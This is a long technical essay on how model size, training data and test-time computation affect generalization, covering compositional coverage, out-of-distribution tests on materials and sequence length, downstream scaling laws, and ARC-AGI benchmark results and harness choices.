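Suppose the training data show that A B X and C D X give the same output, and that A B Y gives Q. Each context that two fragments share, such as X here, is evidence that the fragments are interchangeable. If "A B" and "C D" are interchangeable, C D Y should also give Q, although the training data never show it. A training set's coverage is all the inputs that a learner can reach through such substitutions.

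The team trained transformers on tasks of this form with 50 different tokens. One random table mapped two tokens to a hidden result, and a second combined that result with a third token. Because the tables were random, a model had no other pattern to exploit. With 5,000 training examples, every test case that combined familiar steps had at least one shared context to support it, but one was not enough. In models trained on 10,000 examples, cases with more supporting contexts reached high accuracy much sooner, while those with few lagged even after very long training. Accuracy on cases outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, which is chance level.

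Chang and colleagues then asked how much training data a model needs as the number of tokens grows. They proved that the requirement follows a power law, and the exponent they measured agreed with the proof. The exponent stayed the same when they increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the requirement grew just as fast for large models as for small ones, though a larger model might still need fewer examples by some constant factor. Training models to write out the intermediate step reduced the data they needed.

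Pruthi's answer-only models may have failed completely on random codes partly because they weren't trained for long enough. They trained on 10 to 20 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 500 million for Chang's models, so some of Pruthi's models might have succeeded with more training.

These results support a strict threshold only for the most basic requirement, that every part appears in training and that the training combinations link all the parts together. If this requirement isn't met, the training data don't determine the right answer, and model size makes no difference. Once it is met, accuracy rises gradually with the number of combinations in which each part appears, and larger networks have an advantage. This would explain why larger models did better on unseen pairs in Huang's comparison task, where each token appeared in about 100 training pairs. Zhao's models, by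 contrast, had only two basic operations to combine.

For language models, this means that size should help most with new combinations of common parts. A frequent word or programming command occurs in thousands of different contexts, while a rare one may occur in only a few. Uselis and colleagues point out that even a collection of 400 million captioned images contains few or no examples of many ordinary pairs, such as "melted apple". A larger model has a good chance of handling that pair correctly, because "melted" and "apple" each occur with many other words. It is much less likely to handle a new use of a technical term that appears in only one kind of sentence in its training text.

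## Test data unlike the training data

Test data can also include a whole category that the training data lack, such as a chemical element or any input above a certain length. Many of these tests are easier than they look because the missing cases closely resemble cases in the training data. On the hard ones, more training data can make a model's predictions worse. But few of these experiments vary only the number of parameters, so they are better evidence about the effect of data than about that of model size.

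### Leaving out chemical elements

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests of models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy its elements absorb or release when they combine. For each test, they removed one group of materials from the training data and then tested the model on that group. A group might be all the materials that contain magnesium, that contain any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or that have one type of crystal symmetry. The materials came from three databases, each with between 76,000 and about a million entries.

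The team compared five models: two collections of decision trees, two neural networks built for atomic structures, and one language model that takes a written description of each crystal as input. The main score was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to the total squared error from always predicting the test set's average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does worse than predicting the average scores below 0.

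Most of the tests were easy. In the Materials Project database, the best model, a neural network called ALIGNN, scored above 0.95 on 85% of left-out elements. XGBoost, a much simpler model built from decision trees, did so on 68%. ALIGNN still scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the team left out the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table. Left-out crystal symmetries were easier still. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly puts it in a different symmetry class but hardly changes its structure, so removing every cubic crystal leaves many near-copies in the training data.

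New elements were often easy for a similar reason. ALIGNN and the decision trees describe each element by properties such as its place in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a model trained without magnesium has still been trained on elements with similar values. The language model lacked this information because it treats each element's symbol as a separate token. It predicted ordinary test materials more accurately than the decision trees did, but it was the worst model on most left-out elements. A suitable description can even make up for very limited data. On a dataset of only about 1,200 materials made from six metals, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on each left-out metal, compared with 0.93 on ordinary test cases.

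The failures were mostly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and scores for hydrogen and fluorine fell below 0. The errors were systematic, since ALIGNN predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds but still ranked the compounds fairly well. The number of training examples hardly explained which elements failed. To find the cause, the team trained a second model to correct ALIGNN's errors. The corrections depended mostly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure. The rules that link composition to energy in other compounds apparently do not hold for compounds of these three elements.

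### Inside or outside the training domain

Li and colleagues then checked whether the easy tests went beyond the training data at all. ALIGNN converts each material into a long list of numbers, and a program called UMAP turns each list into a point on a flat map, where materials with similar lists lie close together. The team calculated how densely the training materials surround each test material:

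density at x = (K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)) / n

Here x is the test material's position on the map, and x₁ to xₙ are the positions of the n training materials. K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two points coincide and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. The team counted a test material as inside the training domain if the density at its position exceeded 0.001.

| Left out of training | Test materials inside the training domain |
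|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The measure separated good predictions from bad ones even within a single test. In the oxygen test, the model scored above 0.9 on the materials inside the domain and close to 0 on the rest. In the hydrogen test, it scored 0.8 on the few materials inside the domain.

By Li's measure, nearly all the materials with five or more elements (top row of the table) are inside the training domain. ALIGNN's error on them was lower than on ordinary test cases, and simple decision trees can handle them too. These results count against the interpretation of Merchant and colleagues, who trained networks on materials with up to four elements and presented the networks' success on materials with five or more as an ability that emerges with scale.

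The measure has weaknesses. Flattening a long list of numbers onto a map can distort distances, and density predicts errors only on average. Distances on the map, like those in any learned representation, also depend on what the network has learned, so calling a material "outside the domain" partly describes the model's failure rather than fully explaining it. This dependence matters less for the decision trees, because their descriptions of materials are fixed before training. With those descriptions, 93% of the materials in the test that left out the fifth row of the periodic table were inside the domain.

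### More data and longer training

For test materials inside the domain, more data and longer training steadily reduced the error, as scaling laws would predict. Outside the domain, they reduced the error little or increased it. In the Materials Project database, increasing the training set from 100 materials to 100,000 made ALIGNN's predictions for fluorine compounds worse, while its error on hydrogen compounds first fell and then rose. In the largest database, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 materials to a million. Longer training had a similar effect. When XGBoost was trained without fluorine compounds, its error on them fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then kept rising, while its error on ordinary test cases kept falling.

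When ALIGNN was trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials in the largest database, its errors on hydrogen compounds were spread narrowly around zero. With more training data, the errors shifted upwards and spread out. This suggests that the model had learned the chemistry of other materials more precisely and applied it to hydrogen compounds, where it did not hold.

Li and colleagues increased the data and training time but not the number of parameters. They argue that the models had enough capacity, since the error on ordinary test cases kept falling as data grew. That shows that capacity wasn't limiting ordinary predictions, but a larger network might still have learned a different function for hydrogen. Random forest, one of the two simple tree methods, was the best or second-best model on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, although it did poorly on ordinary materials. This gives only a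 hint about the effect of capacity, because the models also differ in design.

Later materials studies do not fill the gap. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network, each at a fixed size, on between 10,000 and 1.16 million materials chosen in different ways. They tested the networks on materials from the same collection and on a second database with a different chemical mix. Error fell with more data on both tests, but the rate depended on how they chose the training materials. Among training sets of equal size, those that under-represented the chemistry of the test materials gave higher error (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.89). Choosing materials evenly across chemical formulas was slightly worse than choosing at random for one test and markedly better for the other. The second database differed mainly in its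 proportions, so this experiment is closer to Li's easy tests than to the hydrogen test.

*UniHam* (2026), a benchmark for models of electrons in materials, shows how much a network's design can matter. Two networks trained on structures of up to 60 atoms handled structures of up to 444 atoms without trouble. But when the training data lacked whole groups of elements, one network's error rose to 6–8 times its usual level and the other's to 1.9–4.1 times. *BOOM* (2025) tested 15 designs on unfamiliar molecules and found that none did well on every test. Pretraining on other chemical data helped only when those data were related to the property being predicted.

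*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) varies the number of parameters from 28 million to 544 million on a fixed amount of data, and finds that larger models make smaller errors. But this comparison measures overall prediction error, not error on elements missing from training. Repeating Li's hydrogen test at those five sizes would show whether adding parameters improves the predictions that adding data made worse.

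### Inputs longer than any in training

The most common test of this kind for language models uses inputs longer than any in training, because a rule such as column addition applies at every length. Models often fail this test. In one set of experiments in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models were trained on final answers without intermediate steps. On sequences twice as long as any in training, they scored at most 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance, even after training on the largest available dataset.

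Training for longer can make the problem worse, as it did in the materials tests. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on passages of about 2,000 tokens. They then tested how well the models could find information in passages two to four times as long. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps, then declined until the models lost all ability to handle longer inputs. Without weight decay, performance peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training.

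Another standard technique, dropout, greatly reduced the decline. It switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, which makes the network less dependent on details of the training data. The team also limited many layers of a 3-billion-parameter model to the most recent 4,000 tokens, then trained it further with dropout on 4,000-token passages. It could then find a hidden item with perfect accuracy in texts 64 times as long as those passages. Because the method also changed, the larger model's success is not evidence about size. The experiment does show that a model can fail on long inputs because of its training, even if its design and number of parameters would allow it to succeed.

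Theoretical work suggests that the choice of training examples matters. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proved that a transformer can handle longer inputs when the way it processes them internally can be reproduced on shorter inputs from the training data. The paper also calculated how long the training inputs must be for this to happen, and found that more complex tasks need richer data. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) found that lengthening the training inputs can be exponentially more efficient than adding inputs of the same length.

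The long examples can come from a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), researchers trained transformers on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one, and found that the ability to handle long inputs could transfer. A language model may therefore handle long inputs in a task even if its training examples of that task were all short, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a length is new to the model.

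### Prompts that break a rule

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes a test whose prompts could never have occurred in training. The researchers trained small models on artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. A prompt such as "bbaab" breaks the order rule, but a model can still obey the number rule by adding one a.

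The table shows how often two kinds of model followed the unbroken rule. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

| Rule that the model can still obey | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of a's (the string should have started with b) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Properly nested square brackets | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
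| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The transformer's results in the last three rows are evidence that a network can apply a rule to inputs unlike any in its training data, which counts against the claim that networks only ever interpolate. The model didn't need a vast amount of data either, since the training set for the second row contained just 128 strings. The ranking of the two designs is less certain. These scores come from models that always chose the most probable next token, and when the team instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM seemed to do best.

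The team also varied the number of layers and attention heads in the transformer. Larger versions did no better on the language with an even number of a's or on another simple language of the same class. However, the original transformer had not learned the rules of these languages, since it scored below chance even on prompts that broke no rule. The comparison therefore shows that size did not help the transformer learn the rules, but it provides little evidence about whether larger models are better at extending rules they have learned.

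Loss predicted poorly which model would succeed. In the first row, the transformer and the LSTM had almost the same loss on ordinary test strings (0.277 and 0.276), although one followed the rule about half as often as the other. In the second row, the transformer had the higher loss but extended the rule better. As with Ord's two functions, we cannot use the training data to choose between models that differ only on prompts outside those data.

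### Reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

Zhao and colleagues found that their models could not solve letter puzzles that required a new combination of operations. They repeated their tests on models with 62,000 to 14 billion parameters, and both small and large models generally did worse the further a test was from the training data. But in the main experiments, even the larger models had only two basic operations to combine.

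The models' written reasoning reveals more than their final scores. In one test, models had to apply the second of two operations twice after training on the other three pairings. They wrote the correct steps every time but gave the right answer in only 0.01% of cases. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations had to use the reverse order. Their answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), but their steps were always wrong. These models would have appeared to succeed at a new task if only their final answers had been scored.

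Adding a little of the unfamiliar kind of puzzle to the training data worked far better. When it made up just 0.015% of the data in a further round of training, the models quickly learned to solve it. This takes much less compute than training a larger model, but someone has to know in advance what the data is missing.

Zhao and colleagues also derived a limit on how badly a model can do on unfamiliar data:

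test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more examples

B is the highest possible error on one case, and Δ is the total variation distance between training and test data, which is 1 when they have nothing in common. Once Δ reaches one half, the theorem's limit on the error is at least B, which the error can never exceed anyway. The theorem therefore rules out neither success nor failure on wholly unfamiliar cases, and the absence of model size from its formula doesn't show that size is irrelevant.

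### Does a lower loss improve performance on other tasks?

Developers usually care about tasks such as answering questions, so they want to know whether a lower loss leads to better scores. Gadre and colleagues found a regular relationship for the average of 17 tasks:

average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss on a standard collection of web text, and the team estimated ε, k and γ from small models. The average error falls as the loss falls. Using models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the team predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. Loss also fell regularly on German text, even for models trained on web pages filtered to contain only English. Such filters are imperfect, so the models had probably seen some German, but the shift from English to German is still larger than the shift from web pages to books in Kaplan's tests.

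*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the same project's results task by task. Of the 46 tasks that Gadre's team considered, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores declined, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

Both findings can be true because an average hides what happens to its parts. The scores in this invented example show how:

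| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Task B | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Task C | 55% | 58% | 46% |
| Average | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The average rises by exactly 5 points each time, though only Task A improves steadily. Averaging also reduces noise. If each of 17 tasks has an independent random error of 4 points, their average has an error of about 1 point (4/√17).

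Gadre's choice of tasks also helped, because the team kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points or more above chance. This is sensible for forecasting, since small models' scores can't be used to predict performance on tasks they cannot do at all. But it excludes tasks that models begin to learn only at larger sizes, which are the most informative about new abilities. Gadre and colleagues warn that performance on single tasks can be hard to predict.

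Whether scores on a task improve smoothly with scale can depend on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results on ten tasks with those from a second project. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in the second project, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, showed no trend in the second project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 18 out of 46 therefore describes one set of experiments and isn't an estimate of how many abilities improve with scale.

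Loss can also improve long before answers do. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5% while its most likely wrong answer stays at 20%, its loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.0, but it still gives the wrong answer. Conversely, a small further change in the probabilities can turn many wrong answers into right ones at once.

In a follow-up, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the average forecasting error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve. Much of the irregularity can therefore be predicted, but doing so takes more information than the average loss.

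### Tasks on which scaling makes models worse

Researchers call it inverse scaling when a score falls as models grow or their loss improves. McKenzie and colleagues documented such cases in 2023, and some of the 28 irregular tasks in Lourie's study also show it. Inverse scaling can occur when a task requires a model to go against a common pattern. For example, a larger model has learned a proverb better, so it may be more likely to give the usual ending when instructed to write a different one. The largest fine-tuned T5 model made a similar mistake when it created an event called "Team Meeting" instead of inviting the team.

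A simple power law can only keep falling or keep rising, so it cannot describe a score that reverses. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. With one change of direction, it is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the quantity being scaled, such as the number of parameters. The constant a is the limit the error approaches if it keeps falling, and b sets the starting height of the curve. The trend changes around x = d, and f sets how gradually it does so. Well below d, the last factor is close to 1, and the error above a falls as x^(−c₀). Well above d, it changes as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)). If c₀ = 0.3 and c₁ = −0.5, for instance, the error above a falls at first and later grows as x^0.2.

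The team compared this formula with four simpler ones, and it gave the most accurate forecasts on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But fitting it to smaller models cannot reveal a change of direction at much larger sizes. Suppose the trend changes at 100 billion parameters, with f = 0.2 and c₁ = −0.5. At 10 billion parameters, the last factor differs from 1 by about one part in a million, too little for any experiment to detect. Researchers with models of up to 10 billion parameters would see an ordinary power law and have no reason to expect a reversal.

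### How training data link one loss to another

The effect of size is easier to isolate when researchers compare a model's loss on one kind of text with its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The two losses followed a curve of this form:

L_y = E_y + K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

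L_x is the loss on general text, and L_y is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that models trained on a given collection can reach. K and κ describe the shape of the curve.

Changing the training data moved models to a different curve relating loss on general text to loss on the test questions, but changing the number of parameters did not. Larger models reached lower losses, but a small model and a large one with the same loss on general text also had about the same loss on the test questions. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different design, made little difference.

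The effect of the data is clear in three versions of a Llama model with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different collection. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational value, C4 is a general web collection, and the Pile combines many kinds of sources. MMLU contains questions on academic subjects, and HellaSwag contains questions about how everyday scenes continue.

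| Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models have the same average loss on general text but very different losses on the tests. Most of the difference comes from MMLU, and training on C4 gives slightly better results on HellaSwag. The model trained on the Pile has the lowest loss on general text but not on the tests.

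Larger models did about as well on these tests as smaller ones with the same general loss, which fits neither side's strongest claims about size. Larger models should have done worse if extra parameters helped only with text like the training data, and better if they helped models learn general rules in some way that general loss does not reflect. However, the tests were ordinary questions in English and the main models had only about 420 million parameters, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar rules or to models a thousand times larger. The experiments with artificial languages show that the result can fail for prompts that never occur in training, since two designs with the same loss behaved very differently on them.

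### Forecasting from a loss curve

This relationship makes it possible to extend Hoffmann's formula to other kinds of text. With ample data, the loss on general text exceeds its minimum by A/N^α, so the loss on the test questions is:

L_y = E_y + K·A^κ·N^(−ακ)

With α = 0.34, using ten times as many parameters reduces the excess loss on general text to 46% of its previous value. The excess loss on the tests also falls to 46% if κ = 1, but only to 68% if κ = 0.5. In either case, the test loss cannot fall below E_y, which depends on the training data. Adding parameters without changing the data only brings the loss closer to E_y, even if better data would lower E_y itself.

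A forecast also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss on C4 text, RedPajama seemed the better training set for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code instead, C4 seemed better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same. A developer who changes the training data between a small trial and the full run could therefore draw the wrong conclusion even from a regular loss curve.

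Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, tried to solve this by creating new text for measuring loss. A language model extracted the main concepts from the questions in 16 existing tests, and a search program found related web pages. A second model discarded the irrelevant pages, and the first model rewrote the rest into new explanations and problems. Loss on this text predicted average scores in six areas, including coding and mathematics, with a typical error of about 4 percentage points across models of different sizes and designs. When the team changed the training data partway through a run, the relationship between ordinary loss and test scores shifted abruptly, but the relationship for loss on the new text stayed the same.

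The team also trained models with 193 million to 6.2 billion parameters on the same data, and their loss on the special text fell steadily as model size increased. So larger models also do better on text written differently from the training data. But this text covers concepts from established tests and draws on ordinary web pages, so most of its content is probably familiar to the models. The method can measure progress only on abilities that someone has already written test questions for.

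## Puzzles designed to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

In the ARC-AGI tests, every puzzle has its own rule, so solving one doesn't reveal the rule of the next. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has added two more. The best AI systems now score above 95% on all three, after starting close to zero on the first and third. On the first version, making models larger raised scores very little until developers also let them reason before answering. Developers can also train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so it is hard to say how new the test puzzles still are to the models that solve them.

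### A grid puzzle

The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the same hidden rule turns each input into its output. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

```
            Input      Output
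Example 1   3 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
            0 0 5 0    0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0    3 0 5 0

Example 2   0 4 0 0    0 0 0 0
            0 0 0 0    0 4 0 0
            0 4 0 6    0 4 0 6

Test        7 0 8 2    ?
            0 0 1 0
            7 0 0 0
```

Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they land on the bottom edge or on another coloured cell. The first example would also fit a rule that writes each column's colour in the bottom row, but the second example excludes that rule because its second column keeps both 4s. Applying the falling rule to the test input gives an empty top row, then 7 0 8 0, then 7 0 1 2.

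The examples don't show whether cells of different colours stay in order as they fall. People assume that the 8 stays above the 1, because solid objects don't pass through each other. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls such basic expectations about objects and shapes "Core Knowledge", and the designers try to make puzzles that require nothing else.

Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps. For example, the cells might fall towards the edge with a grey bar, and then the tallest pile might change colour. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

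### A game without instructions

The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced.

The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played the game with software that let the model run its own code. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols' movements, and compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

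The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the model)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. One that needs five times as many scores 4%, and the test stops it at that point. Later levels count for more. A model could therefore finish every level of every game and still score only 25%, if it took twice as many actions as the person on each level.

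When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Hidden test sets

Developers could train a model on the answers to public puzzles, so the foundation bases its official scores on hidden puzzles. The third version has 25 public games for demonstration and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It uses the fully private set for a competition in which entries run offline.

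Hiding the puzzles stops a model from memorizing their answers, but doesn't stop a developer from training it on puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore made the hidden games work differently from the public ones. They also checked whether two games were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

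The table shows scores for OpenAI's models. For the first two versions of the test, it gives the best score in each model family. All scores for the third version come from the foundation's standard harness.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
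| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The first three rows come from an announcement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The 2026 scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the final score for the third version and the competition results that the foundation released on 4 December.

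For four years, larger models and more training data hardly raised scores on the first version. In 2020, a program without any language model won that year's competition by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. It scored about 20%, higher than GPT-4o did later. *ARC-AGI-3* gives Chollet's explanation that models without test-time computation only interpolate.

Another possible explanation is that these models had to answer immediately. The small transformers that Pruthi's team trained on random codes also failed when they could not write out the steps. The early scores therefore show that size was not enough for models that answered without writing out steps, but larger models may still have learned something useful for these puzzles.

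### Computing and training during the test

OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, making about half as many errors. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so reasoning was not the only change from earlier models.

Test-time computation suits these puzzles because a system can propose a rule, apply it to the example inputs and reject it if any output is wrong. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from late 2025 that does this with computer code. It runs the code for each puzzle, fixes any errors and combines the results of several independent runs. ARC Prize (2025) calls such cycles "refinement loops".

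Suppose a model proposes the right rule once in every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 172 of them have an 82% chance of including the right rule. The check can't always identify it, because a wrong rule may also fit all the examples. And if the model has no chance of proposing the right rule, more attempts won't help. Search can therefore make better use of what a model has learned, but only if the model has learned something relevant.

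A second method changes the model's parameters during the test by training it briefly on the new puzzle's examples, and often on rotated or recoloured copies of them, before it answers. The strongest results in the 2024 competition came from this method. Vakde goes further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, training a small transformer from scratch during the test on the public training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles. The training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

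### Lost memory and the choice of harness

When the third version launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, the highest score of any company's model. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July, which was still low for a model that OpenAI said had solved long-standing mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to the harness, the software that passed the games to the model.

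The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 pictures would fit. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of that level before reaching the end.

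OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. The parameters were the same in both runs, so lost memory explains much of the earlier low score. The new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. It is also hard to compare with Claude Opus 5's July score of 30.2%, which came from the harder hidden games.

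The foundation prefers a common harness because it wants to compare models under identical conditions, without software tailored to the test. Its own experiments show that such software can mislead. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

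Chollet nevertheless accepted OpenAI's two settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude a harness built for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes one score from its standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model itself writes, and another from a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own features for retaining reasoning and compressing the conversation.

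| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even changes which model ranks first: Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, although news reports often use 99.9% for Astra. The gain is still large, and better memory in the harness cannot explain it. The newer model must be better at understanding the games, at writing useful notes, or both.

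Memory can also replace some of the reasoning a model does before each move. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. The adapter is the better test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness also tests how well a model can summarize its own knowledge.

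### How much size matters

The foundation's competitions are useful for judging the effect of model size because entries must run offline on limited hardware and so cannot use the largest commercial models. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. During the 2024 competition, the best score on the first version of the test rose from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) found similar progress on a separate leaderboard where people could use large commercial models and 1,000 times the compute.

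ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. The third-placed paper, on CompressARC, describes a network that learns from a single puzzle with no earlier training. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples and uses no neural network. The table compares these systems with competition entries. Some of the scores come from public puzzles, so small differences mean little.

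| System | Parameters | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Not a pretrained model | Trains on one puzzle | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Small | Trains from scratch during the test | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Revises its answer repeatedly | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | None | Searches for short programs | – | 13% |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 4 billion | Artificial puzzles, training during the test | – | 24% |
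| A 2026 entry | 76 million | Trained from scratch | – | 36% |

The Tiny Recursive Model is 25,000 times smaller than GPT-3, which scored 0% on the first version. The 76-million-parameter entry scored higher than the previous year's winner with about a fiftieth of the parameters. NVARC scored 24% alone and 31.5% when combined with AlexNot, so AlexNot also made up for something NVARC lacked. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) put the cost of that year's winning score at 20 cents per puzzle.

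Scores were much higher in the 2026 competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, reached 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not give the size of Chen's model or its exact method. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles. Chen's score is only a few points below GPT-6.2's 95.8%, so solving most of these puzzles does not require the largest commercial models.

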